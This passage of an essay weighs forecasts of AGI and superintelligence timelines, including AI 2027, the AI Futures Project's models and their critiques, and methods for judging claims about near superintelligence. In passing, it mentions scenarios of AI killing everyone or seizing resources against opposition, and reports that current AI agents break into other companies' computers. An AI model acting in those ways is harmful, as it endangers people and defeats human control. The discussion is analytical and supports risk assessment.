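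Nobody has measured these inputs well. Anthropic's internal survey in April found an average uplift of 4. Using that figure and a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from the company's surveys, makes the date a year earlier, May 2027. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Using a starting uplift of 1.2 and Kokotajlo's other guesses makes the date a year later, May 2029.

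The group also tried a third method, extrapolating the leading AI company's revenue. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capability index. One reader objected that a company can sell more AI without getting closer to AI that works without human programmers.

All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. This agreement deserves only a little weight. The same few people guessed the inputs for every method, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously chosen values that fit their existing views. Lifland had also looked at the results of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs. All three methods could also fail together if AI progress slowed.

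A simple extrapolation ignores AI's contribution to AI research, so the group's full model adds a feedback loop like the one in the economists' equations. In *AI Futures Model*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had, largely because they expected AI to help less with research before that point. In August they added the time needed to train a new model before anyone can use a better algorithm, which is the same limit as Ord's generation time. This change made very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely in their model.

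### Asking experts and crowds

Surveys can include reasons for doubt that trend lines miss, but people's answers depend heavily on the question. In an early survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists to predict how the panel would later judge which scenario of AI progress had come true, then reported the answers as if they were the chances of each scenario. A physicist who blogs as titotal explains the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

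A forecaster might see a 30% chance of rapid progress and think everyone would recognize it if it happened. She then expects either 0% or 100% of the panel to vote for "rapid", and her best single guess may well be 0%. Someone else might expect borderline progress, with 30% of the panel voting for "rapid". Their answers can't be read as probabilities of the same thing. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, as comments on its *Introducing LEAP* acknowledge. Its 2026 AGI question avoids this mistake by asking directly for a probability, though the event it asks about is still a majority opinion.

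Survey results also depend on who answers, since people who think AGI is near may be keener to fill in a survey about it. AI Impacts checked for this in its survey of 2,778 researchers and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That offers some reassurance about who replied, but the check doesn't address bias in who chooses to become an AI researcher.

Metaculus lets anyone forecast and combines the answers, so its medians can change within days of news. Its median date for general AI moved later, from October 2032 in late July to February 2033 on 4 September, even though Astra had been released the day before. Metaculus users have a good record on short-term questions, but that record may not carry over to dates this far off.

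80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters. All had shortened their estimates in recent years, and none seemed especially reliable. The AI Impacts date, for instance, was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey, so the next survey could easily move it a long way again.

### AI 2027 as a test case

The best-known forecast of this kind, *AI 2027*, is a story published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Scott Alexander and others. It follows an imaginary company called OpenBrain month by month. AI automates much of OpenBrain's coding in 2026, China then concentrates its AI efforts, and by the end of 2027 AI research has produced superintelligence. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills everyone. The forecast draws on trends, wargames and experience at OpenAI, according to a summary that Manuel reproduces in a piece also titled *AI 2027*.

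*AI 2027* never called 2027 a near-certain date. Lifland said on episode 50 of AXRP (2026), an AI safety podcast, that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead complain that newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with new medians. A forecast's most likely year can easily differ from its median. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and each of the next five years 10%, the most likely year is 2027 but the median falls in 2030.

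Here are the two men's medians for AGI over time. The April 2026 dates are approximate because they are based on the shift of about a year and a half that *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports.

| When they forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
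| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

Since late 2020, Kokotajlo's median forecast has always fallen between 2027 and 2030, so we will soon see whether he was right. Many older forecasts instead stayed twenty years away as time passed. Lifland's median has moved by decades, mostly because AI did better than he expected.

#### How the authors grade it

In April 2026 the authors estimated that the world was moving about 65% as fast as the story. In August they raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the story's pace, an event it placed 20 months after publication would take about 27 months, and the authors calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

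AI 2027 was right about coding automation in early 2026, according to its authors, and roughly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind. It was wrong about China merging its AI projects, which doesn't appear to have happened by mid-2026. It also gave OpenBrain, its fictional AI company, better security than real AI companies have. Its biggest numerical miss was public attention to AI, which didn't rise in the survey the authors had chosen.

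This is a decent record for such a specific forecast, but the authors graded it themselves, and the result depends on which measures they include. They dropped some older predictions from the August comparison and revised their estimate of how much AI was helping programmers when the story began. The first 20 months are also the easy part to predict, because the story's most extreme claims are about 2027.

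#### The dispute over its model

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the calculations behind the date. One version of the model started with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and made each doubling 10% shorter than the one before. The first *n* doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*)/0.1 months

which never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* is. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value. An AI that began with a horizon of one nanosecond, and needed a trillion years to count as a superhuman coder, would still get there in time. This is the runaway equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r* again, with *r* at about 1.15.

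The model used this curve in only about 40 to 45% of its runs, and an ordinary exponential in most of the rest. Even so, when a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035, which casts doubt on the idea that the forecast came mainly from METR's data. titotal also found that the original model treated the 10% figure as certain, although it strongly affects the result, and that one of the arguments for faster growth in fact supported slower growth.

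The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) accepts several of these points. The group paid titotal and another critic $500 each for finding errors. Fixing the errors and making some other improvements moved the median for a superhuman coder in Lifland's horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

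But the group stood by faster-than-exponential growth, and said it should have given that possibility more weight. Its main argument is that an AI much more capable than people would beat them at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which exponential growth can never reach. That is a good reason to expect growth to become faster than exponential eventually, if such an AI is possible. It doesn't show that this starts at a 15-minute horizon, or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before.

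titotal didn't offer an alternative date, and advised people to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The group replied that the alternative to a model is "vibes", and that people deciding whether to spend years at law school need some rough probability. That seems right to me, but a model with this many guesses in it should make readers only slightly more confident than a thoughtful guess would. The correction moved the date by more than two years, and no new fact about AI was involved.

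### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Ord expects AI progress to slow noticeably from 2027, mainly because of how much computing power further progress requires. Recent gains have come partly from reinforcement learning, which began as a tiny share of training, so companies could multiply it many times over without raising the total bill much. Once it makes up a large share of training, another tenfold increase means paying for nearly ten times as much computing. Letting models think for longer also improves their answers, but companies have to pay for the extra computing every time someone uses the model.

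Greenblatt likewise expected in 2025 that growth in computing power would start to slow around 2029. After GPT-5 came out, he lowered his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a 2026 interview, Kokotajlo answers that people have often said deep learning was about to stall and have been wrong every time. That record is a fair reason to distrust vague predictions of a stall, but it is weaker against a specific argument about cost, since even very rich companies can't keep multiplying their spending by ten.

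Companies can also slow down on purpose. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and in September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. At one doubling every four months, a two-week pause matters little because it loses only about an eighth of a doubling. A year without progress would mean three fewer doublings.

Kokotajlo's forecast assumes there won't be a long pause in AI development, so one wouldn't prove him wrong. This assumption makes the forecast harder to score. If AGI arrives in 2031 after several pauses, people will have to argue about how much the pauses delayed it. He hopes AGI will arrive later than he forecasts, and his group's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes about a decade of slower, more open development.

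### Why an AGI date is not a singularity date

Each AGI forecast gives a date for reaching some level of ability, but an intelligence explosion depends on how fast AI improves after that. The AI Futures Project therefore forecasts superintelligence separately, and its members adjust that later stage by hand because they don't fully trust their model. Halstead, for example, required at least six months between the Automated Coder and AGI in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for bottlenecks the model might have missed.

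The expert panel seems to think AGI could arrive without transforming the world quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, comparable to electricity, and 11% to level 10, comparable to the rise of humans. The panel's other answers imply a chance of AGI by 2040 of a little over 20%. Even if every level 10 future included AGI, only about half of the futures with AGI by 2040 would reach level 10. This comparison is rough because the level 10 and AGI figures come from separate questions and use different averages.

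AGI might be too expensive to be worth using at first. Under the panel's definition, an AI that does the work of a $100,000-a-year accountant for $500,000 a year counts as AGI. Few firms would replace their accountants at that price, so AGI could exist for a while before it had much effect on the economy. The price would probably fall, perhaps quickly, but predicting how fast requires a separate forecast.

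## How should one weigh a claim that superintelligence is near?

Public claims about superintelligence rarely include the dates and definitions that forecasters use. A reader can weigh one in five steps: turn it into a forecast, ask for the right kind of evidence, choose a starting probability, update it on the evidence, and check the result by multiplying the probabilities of each part of the argument. Wang's essay of 22 November 2026 is good practice because he gives reasons for his conclusion.

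### Turn the claim into a forecast

Wang's claim that "superintelligence is arriving" has no date. He mentions the next year only as the period when people's choices will matter most. According to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026), he also said that AI could soon do AI research on its own and become "clearly superhuman" at improving itself. If neither has happened by 2032, he could still say that both are on their way.

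Two forecasts for the end of 2028 would capture most of his meaning:

1. An AI company has released a leading model for which AI did all the research, with no person choosing the experiments.
2. In at least 18 of 20 fields, from law to civil engineering, leading experts prefer AI's work on month-long projects to the work of the best people in the field, without knowing which is which.

If Wang thinks the date is too early or the tests are unfair, he could offer his own, and readers would learn what he means. Donovan (2025) complains in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* that nobody knows how to measure a superintelligence, whereas the goal in fusion energy is clear. The second test is crude, but unlike Wang's original sentence, it could show that he is wrong.

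Two of Wang's qualifications would make a failed forecast easy to excuse. He could blame any delay on the "plumbing" that he says is still missing. If superintelligence didn't arrive, he could credit wiser decisions, because he says the path isn't inevitable. Both excuses might be true. A forecaster should therefore say in advance how long the plumbing will take and which decisions would make the forecast no longer apply.

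It also helps to ask what would change a speaker's mind. In *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, lists five beliefs and says that giving up any of them would make the reply's author much more sympathetic to the critics. One is that AI's work on itself can create a feedback loop with doubling times closer to weeks than to years.

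Sceptics can be just as clear. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. Lindsay defines AGI as a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas. This definition is very demanding, but one such system would prove the claim wrong.

### Ask for evidence of the right kind

Wang's evidence, the Riemann proof and o3's earlier competition results, mainly supports the first of the five claims, but his conclusions are about superintelligence, self-improvement and control. Those conclusions also need the premise that the scientific and technical problems of making AI more capable are "likely solved". The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* calls this premise bold, and one proof can't show that it is true.

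Each of his conclusions needs its own evidence:

| Conclusion | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | better work than the best people's in many fields, including ones where only experts can judge it |
| Self-improvement | a pace of progress that keeps rising, with signs that AI is the cause |
| Control | AI that gains resources against competent opposition and keeps them |

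METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, which is the kind of evidence required in the second row. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, adds that METR thinks AI itself probably caused most of the current acceleration. This is one doubling at one company, but it supports Wang's conclusion about self-improvement more directly than any theorem does.

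### Choose a starting probability

Before looking at the details of a claim, it helps to ask how often similar claims have come true. Those similar claims are called a reference class, and a claim usually fits more than one.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a record of failures into a probability. After *n* attempts that all failed, it gives the next one a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding. By 2012, 15 of the dated forecasts of human-level AI that Armstrong and Sotala collected had come due, and all had failed. The rule gives the next one a 1/17 chance of being right, or about 6%.

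*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) explains why the rule works badly when applied to the years since AI research began. Before the first year of trying, there were no failures, so *n* is zero and the rule gives that year a 50% chance of producing AGI. Davidson still treated the search for AGI as a series of trials, but he based the chance of early success on other ambitious research and on past technologies. His central estimate was about 8% for AGI by 2036, and other plausible assumptions gave 1% to 18%. Spread evenly over 15 years, 8% is about 1% for any two-year period.

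Past accelerations in growth are another possible reference class. MIRI cites the economist Robin Hanson, who counts four earlier turning points of this size: animal minds, human beings, farming and industry. The last two fall within roughly 10,000 years, which gives about a 0.04% chance of a turning point in any two years. But the world economy now grows far faster than it did in the farming era, when output took about a thousand years to double. If a turning point comes about once every ten doublings, and output now doubles about every 23 years, the chance in any two years is close to 1%. The two calculations use the same history, but their results differ by a factor of more than 20.

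| Reference class | Starting chance for about two years |
|---|---|
| Dated forecasts of human-level AI | 6% |
| The search for AGI, by Davidson's method | 1% |
| Growth accelerations, counted in years | 0.04% |
| Growth accelerations, counted in doublings | 1% |
| General-purpose technologies | 17% |

The last row comes from applying Laplace's rule to steam power, electricity, computers and the internet, none of which transformed the economy within a few years of becoming usable. After four failures in four cases, the rule gives the next technology a 1/6 chance of doing so. With so few cases, that figure mostly reflects the rule's starting assumption. It is also the chance of transforming the economy, not of building a superintelligence.

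Using near-term forecasts about AI tests as the reference class would favour the optimists instead. Williams notes that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. This is a good reason not to start from 0.04%, though a gold-medal score is far short of superintelligence.

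Experts have already taken the trend in capabilities into account in their current forecasts. Someone who starts from Kokotajlo's date and then raises the probability because time horizons are growing quickly is counting the same evidence twice.

### Update on the evidence

Suppose a reader puts the probability that superintelligence arrives by the end of 2028 at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, which is on the generous side. If the Riemann proof is three times as likely in a world where superintelligence arrives by then as in one where it doesn't, Bayes' rule raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%.

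A reader who started from 1% would reach only 3% with the same evidence. Two people can therefore agree about what the proof shows and still disagree widely about how likely the claim is.

The factor of three is a judgment, and it is easily confused with how surprising the proof was. Hardly anyone expected a proof in 2026, including people who expected superintelligence soon. If believers would have given it a 6% chance and doubters 2%, the factor is three, just as it would be with 90% and 30%. If both groups would have given it 2%, the proof should not change the probability, even though it was very surprising.

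OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, on another famous problem in the same year, should raise the probability by less than the first result did, because the two are far from independent. Both came from recent language models working on problems where Lean could check every step. Once a reader knows that AI can solve one problem of this kind, a second success is likely whether or not superintelligence is near. If the chance of that second success is 90% when superintelligence is near and 75% when it isn't, the odds are multiplied by 1.2, and the probability rises from 25% to about 29%. Tripling the odds again, which would give 50%, would be right only if knowing about one result didn't make the other more or less likely within either kind of world.

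For the same reason, proving 50 more theorems would add less evidence than one AI success of a different kind, such as designing a new experiment that specialists preferred to their own.

Anyone who counts the Riemann proof in Wang's favour should also count unfavourable evidence against him, using the same calculation. In November, METR's staff reviewed AI evaluations that models had designed and judged none of them useful. If that result is half as likely when superintelligence is two years away as when it is not, the probability falls from 29% to about 17%. The drop could well be smaller, because a model might improve enormously in two years.

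### Multiply the steps

Another way to check a claim is to break the argument into steps that all have to succeed. Wang's might go like this:

1. The ability behind the proof carries over to work that no computer can check.
2. AI then takes over nearly all AI research.
3. Progress speeds up instead of waiting for chips and experiments.
4. It continues until AI is far better than the best people in nearly every field.
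5. All this happens by the end of 2028, without a long pause or shortage.

If each of five steps has an 80% chance of succeeding given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. People who find every step plausible are often surprised that the conclusion is probably false.

The same method can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps at 80% each give a total of 11%, and twenty give about 1%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which made the total about 2%, but Trump won. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* objects that, on these numbers, Trump would still have had only a 25% chance of passing the last two stages after passing the first four. Someone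 who had watched him pass four would surely have concluded that he was a stronger candidate than they had thought. The article doesn't blame Silver for the low total, since many people were surprised that Trump won.

Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's first correction, to multiply conditional probabilities. The probability of step 3 should assume a world where AI already does nearly all AI research, not today's world. People also tend to avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, even for steps that are almost certain. An argument may also treat a step as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. For instance, AI could become superhuman in many fields through ordinary human research, without step 2.

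Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is still a valid method. Kaufman had used it to estimate the chance that frozen bodies could one day be revived. According to Yudkowsky's *The multiple stage fallacy*, when Yudkowsky criticized him, Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps. A useful safeguard is to split a step in two and see whether the overall estimate changes. If a step has an 80% chance, two equally likely halves should have about 89% each. Someone who gives each half 80% is letting the number of steps change the estimate.

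Believers can make the opposite mistake, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. If ten independent routes to superintelligence each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If the true chance for each is 3%, the total is only 26%, so small overestimates add up to a large one. The routes may also not be independent, since they may all depend on the same supply of chips.

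For Wang's claim, updating gave 17% and multiplying gave 33%. The inputs to both were illustrative, but real estimates disagree by at least this much. When the two methods give such different answers, neither is accurate to within a few points.

### Arguments from motive

Many critics skip these steps and ask who benefits. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay, the literary scholar O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He argues that it justifies enormous valuations for companies without steady profits and makes the people building AI seem indispensable as guardians. In his view, the habit of placing AI a couple of decades away also helps companies attract investment while putting off accountability. Lindsay, who studies security at Georgia Tech, adds that the large AI companies ask for safety rules, which would burden smaller competitors,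 and that defence contractors profit from talk of a race with China.

These motives are real. Anthropic's shares had been trading for one day when its mathematician announced the Riemann proof. Wang's motives are less clear. He praised a rival company's result, which did Meta no obvious good. But in a follow-up post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he said he was proud of Meta's safety work and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on all AI companies to devote most of their computing power to serving customers instead of to self-improvement. That might be sensible, but Meta would also give up less by doing it than any rival that is ahead in automating research.

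Bayes' rule shows how much a motive matters. Suppose an executive would announce superintelligence with a 90% chance if it were near and a 30% chance if it weren't. His announcement then triples the odds that it is near. If he would announce it 90% of the time either way, because it helps his company, the announcement leaves the odds unchanged. So a strong motive can make testimony worthless, but it can't make it evidence that the claim is false. The reader is then left with the evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker's word. Lean's kernel accepted the Riemann proof, and that result doesn't depend on anyone's financial interests. Criticism of METR's trend has to address its tasks and timings.

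Not everyone who gives these warnings has a commercial motive. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* notes that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says he thinks that today's companies can't build superintelligence, but the more he talks to sources connected to them, the more he believes they are sincerely committed to the idea. Sincerity removes one reason for distrust, but sincere people can still persuade each other of things that aren't true.

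Prospect objects to how the warnings are framed, not to the probabilities they give. It argues that journalists let the industry set the terms of the debate when they treat the people who build AI as the natural experts on its future. That is a good reason to interview more linguists, economists and historians, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular forecast will come true.

Sceptics have incentives as well. LeCun has co-founded a company betting on a different kind of AI from today's language models. Donovan works for a foundation that campaigns for science, and he argues that AI is taking money from other research. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* observes that the investor Peter Thiel has stakes in several AI companies and warns against regulating AI out of fear. Reputation can matter as much as money. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander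 accuses Pinker, a psychologist, of doubting at each new generation of models since 2019 that AI would get more intelligent. A person who has said this for seven years will find it embarrassing to stop. Pinker's arguments may still be good, and readers should treat them the same way they treat Wang's.

### Arguments from form

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, made the best-known argument that belief in superintelligence simply looks wrong. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People", he set out six premises behind Bostrom's book, such as that minds arise from ordinary physics and that an AI would want to improve itself. He found some of them easy to accept. But he also asked his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years, and whose case seems unanswerable after an hour of talk. His advice is to remember that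 the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, a passage reprinted in (Roughly) Daily's *If everybody contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains* (2023). This is the "outside view", which considers who believes the arguments and how, while the "inside view" considers the arguments themselves.

MIRI replies that the outside view can be used just as easily to dismiss unusual ideas that are true. Most people who thought they could fly were wrong, but anyone who predicted from that record that the Wright brothers would fail was also wrong. One had to look at the engineering to tell the Wright brothers from the others.

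The UFO story is convincing because the visitors offer nothing except persuasion. A group that recruits people at their front doors will send its best talkers whether or not a UFO is coming, so their persuasiveness is hardly evidence. The same is true of an eloquent essay about AI, but a forecast that could have failed and didn't does count as evidence. Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because nobody could test it by experiment (quoted in Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*, 2026). That was a fair criticism in 2016, when language models could barely write a paragraph, but researchers have since tested how well AI breaks into networks, changes people's minds and does research.

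The most popular argument of this kind compares AGI talk to religion. Lindsay describes it as a prophecy in which believers upload their minds and live forever while everyone else suffers. The historian Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, agrees that these ideas have religious roots. During the First World War, the Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin already expected a planetary mind to take humanity's place. Medieval theologians worried about a being that had unlimited power over matter and minds and couldn't be bound by any human morality, much as people now worry about a hostile superintelligence.

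Moynihan doesn't think this disproves the risks, and he explains why with an older dispute. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress was illegitimate because it was disguised Christian prophecy. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people had developed the idea for themselves, partly because the promised end of the world repeatedly failed to come. They then extended it to answer questions that religion had taught them to ask, such as what history is for.

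If Blumenberg is right, a claim's resemblance to religion can show which parts of it to distrust. In Wang's essay, the parts about coding and mathematics don't draw on prophecy. The part about a machine a thousand times smarter in every field sounds much more like prophecy, and it also has the least evidence.

### Responsible scepticism

In an essay published on the same day as Wang's, Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, describes a "superintelligence perspective" with three parts: within a few years AI will automate most AI research and speed it up dramatically, this will quickly produce systems far better than the best people at virtually everything, and those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. He is sceptical of it, but he wants to be responsibly sceptical. That means accepting how fast AI is improving, without dismissing it as fancy autocomplete, confidently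 predicting that progress is about to stop, or assuming that human minds contain something no machine could copy.

Williams thinks the strongest sceptical arguments cast doubt on the speed and scale of AI progress but not on its direction. In his view, they show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and change more gradual than believers expect. He knows of no sceptical argument that settles the matter, so he says responsible sceptics have to admit that the "crazy AI people" might be right.

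In Mounk's *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, Williams expects AI to bring a revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in much less time.

One weakness of this position is that being right about direction is easy. Herbert Simon was right about the direction in 1965 when he predicted that machines would do any work a person can do, but his date was badly wrong. Alexander's reply to Pinker also supports a direction but not a date. He argues that each GPT model is more intelligent than the last, so at some point one will exceed human intelligence. That may well be true, but "at some point" could be 2028 or 2060, and a government would prepare very differently for each.

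Still, the distinction helps in assessing Wang's claim. The evidence that AI will do more and more of AI research is strong, and people who doubt his timing should acknowledge this. But he hasn't supported his claims about how fast this will happen or that it will extend to every other field.

### What to believe and what to prepare for

People buy fire insurance without believing their house will burn down. A precaution against an unlikely loss can make sense if the loss would be large and the precaution is cheap. It is worth taking if it costs less than the size of the loss multiplied by how much the precaution lowers the probability of that loss.

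An AI disaster can be worth guarding against even if its probability is far below 50%, but the probability still matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, and a $20 billion safeguard would lower that chance by a tenth, to 4.5%. The safeguard would save $50 billion on average, so it is worth buying. If the chance were only 1%, lowering it by a tenth would save $10 billion on average, which is less than the safeguard's price.

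Cegłowski opens his talk with the physicists who built the first atomic bomb. Someone asked whether a test could set the atmosphere on fire. This was worth checking even if they thought it unlikely, because the calculation took little effort and the loss would have been total. They could rely on well-understood laws of nuclear physics. No such laws exist for AI, so researchers have to learn by testing much of what the physicists could learn by calculation.

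One objection is that a large enough threat could justify any policy. If the loss is human extinction and one counts every person who might ever live, even a one-in-a-billion chance seems to outweigh everything else. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging: a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance he is telling the truth outweighs the money. O'Sullivan objects that this reasoning puts hypothetical future lives ahead of people who are suffering now. New Humanist adds that frightened democracies may use emergency powers and suspend freedoms.

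A large enough promise can determine policy, just as a large enough threat can. Donovan describes people who say society should bet on AI because a superintelligence would solve problems such as climate change. Newport blames this kind of thinking for OpenAI's carelessness before the Hugging Face attack, since a company that thinks humanity's fate depends on winning a race will worry less about damage along the way.

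The objection is strongest against tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate, and weaker here. New Humanist reports that AI experts surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% that superintelligence, if people build it, would cause human extinction or permanent loss of power within a century. These experts may be wrong, but 5% is not a tiny probability. Calling a risk "speculative" also doesn't replace estimating its probability. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, makes a related point against Narayanan and Kapoor when it rejects giving some risks low priority because they have been labelled "speculative".

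Precautions have their own risks, which should be weighed too. A worldwide ban on large training runs might delay cures for diseases, and enforcing it might require intrusive surveillance. Independent testing and better computer security have much smaller downsides, and they would be useful even if superintelligence never came, because today's agents already break into other companies' computers. MIRI similarly argues for starting early, because little is lost by doing so if the dangers are easy to avoid, and much is lost by waiting if they are not. This argument is convincing for research and testing, but much less so for measures that would do serious harm if the threat turned out to be imaginary.

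Governments could decide in advance what evidence would trigger expensive measures. A reasonable trigger would be the forecast about AI doing all the research for a leading model coming true. Believers and sceptics could agree on the response now, even while they disagree about whether it will ever be needed.
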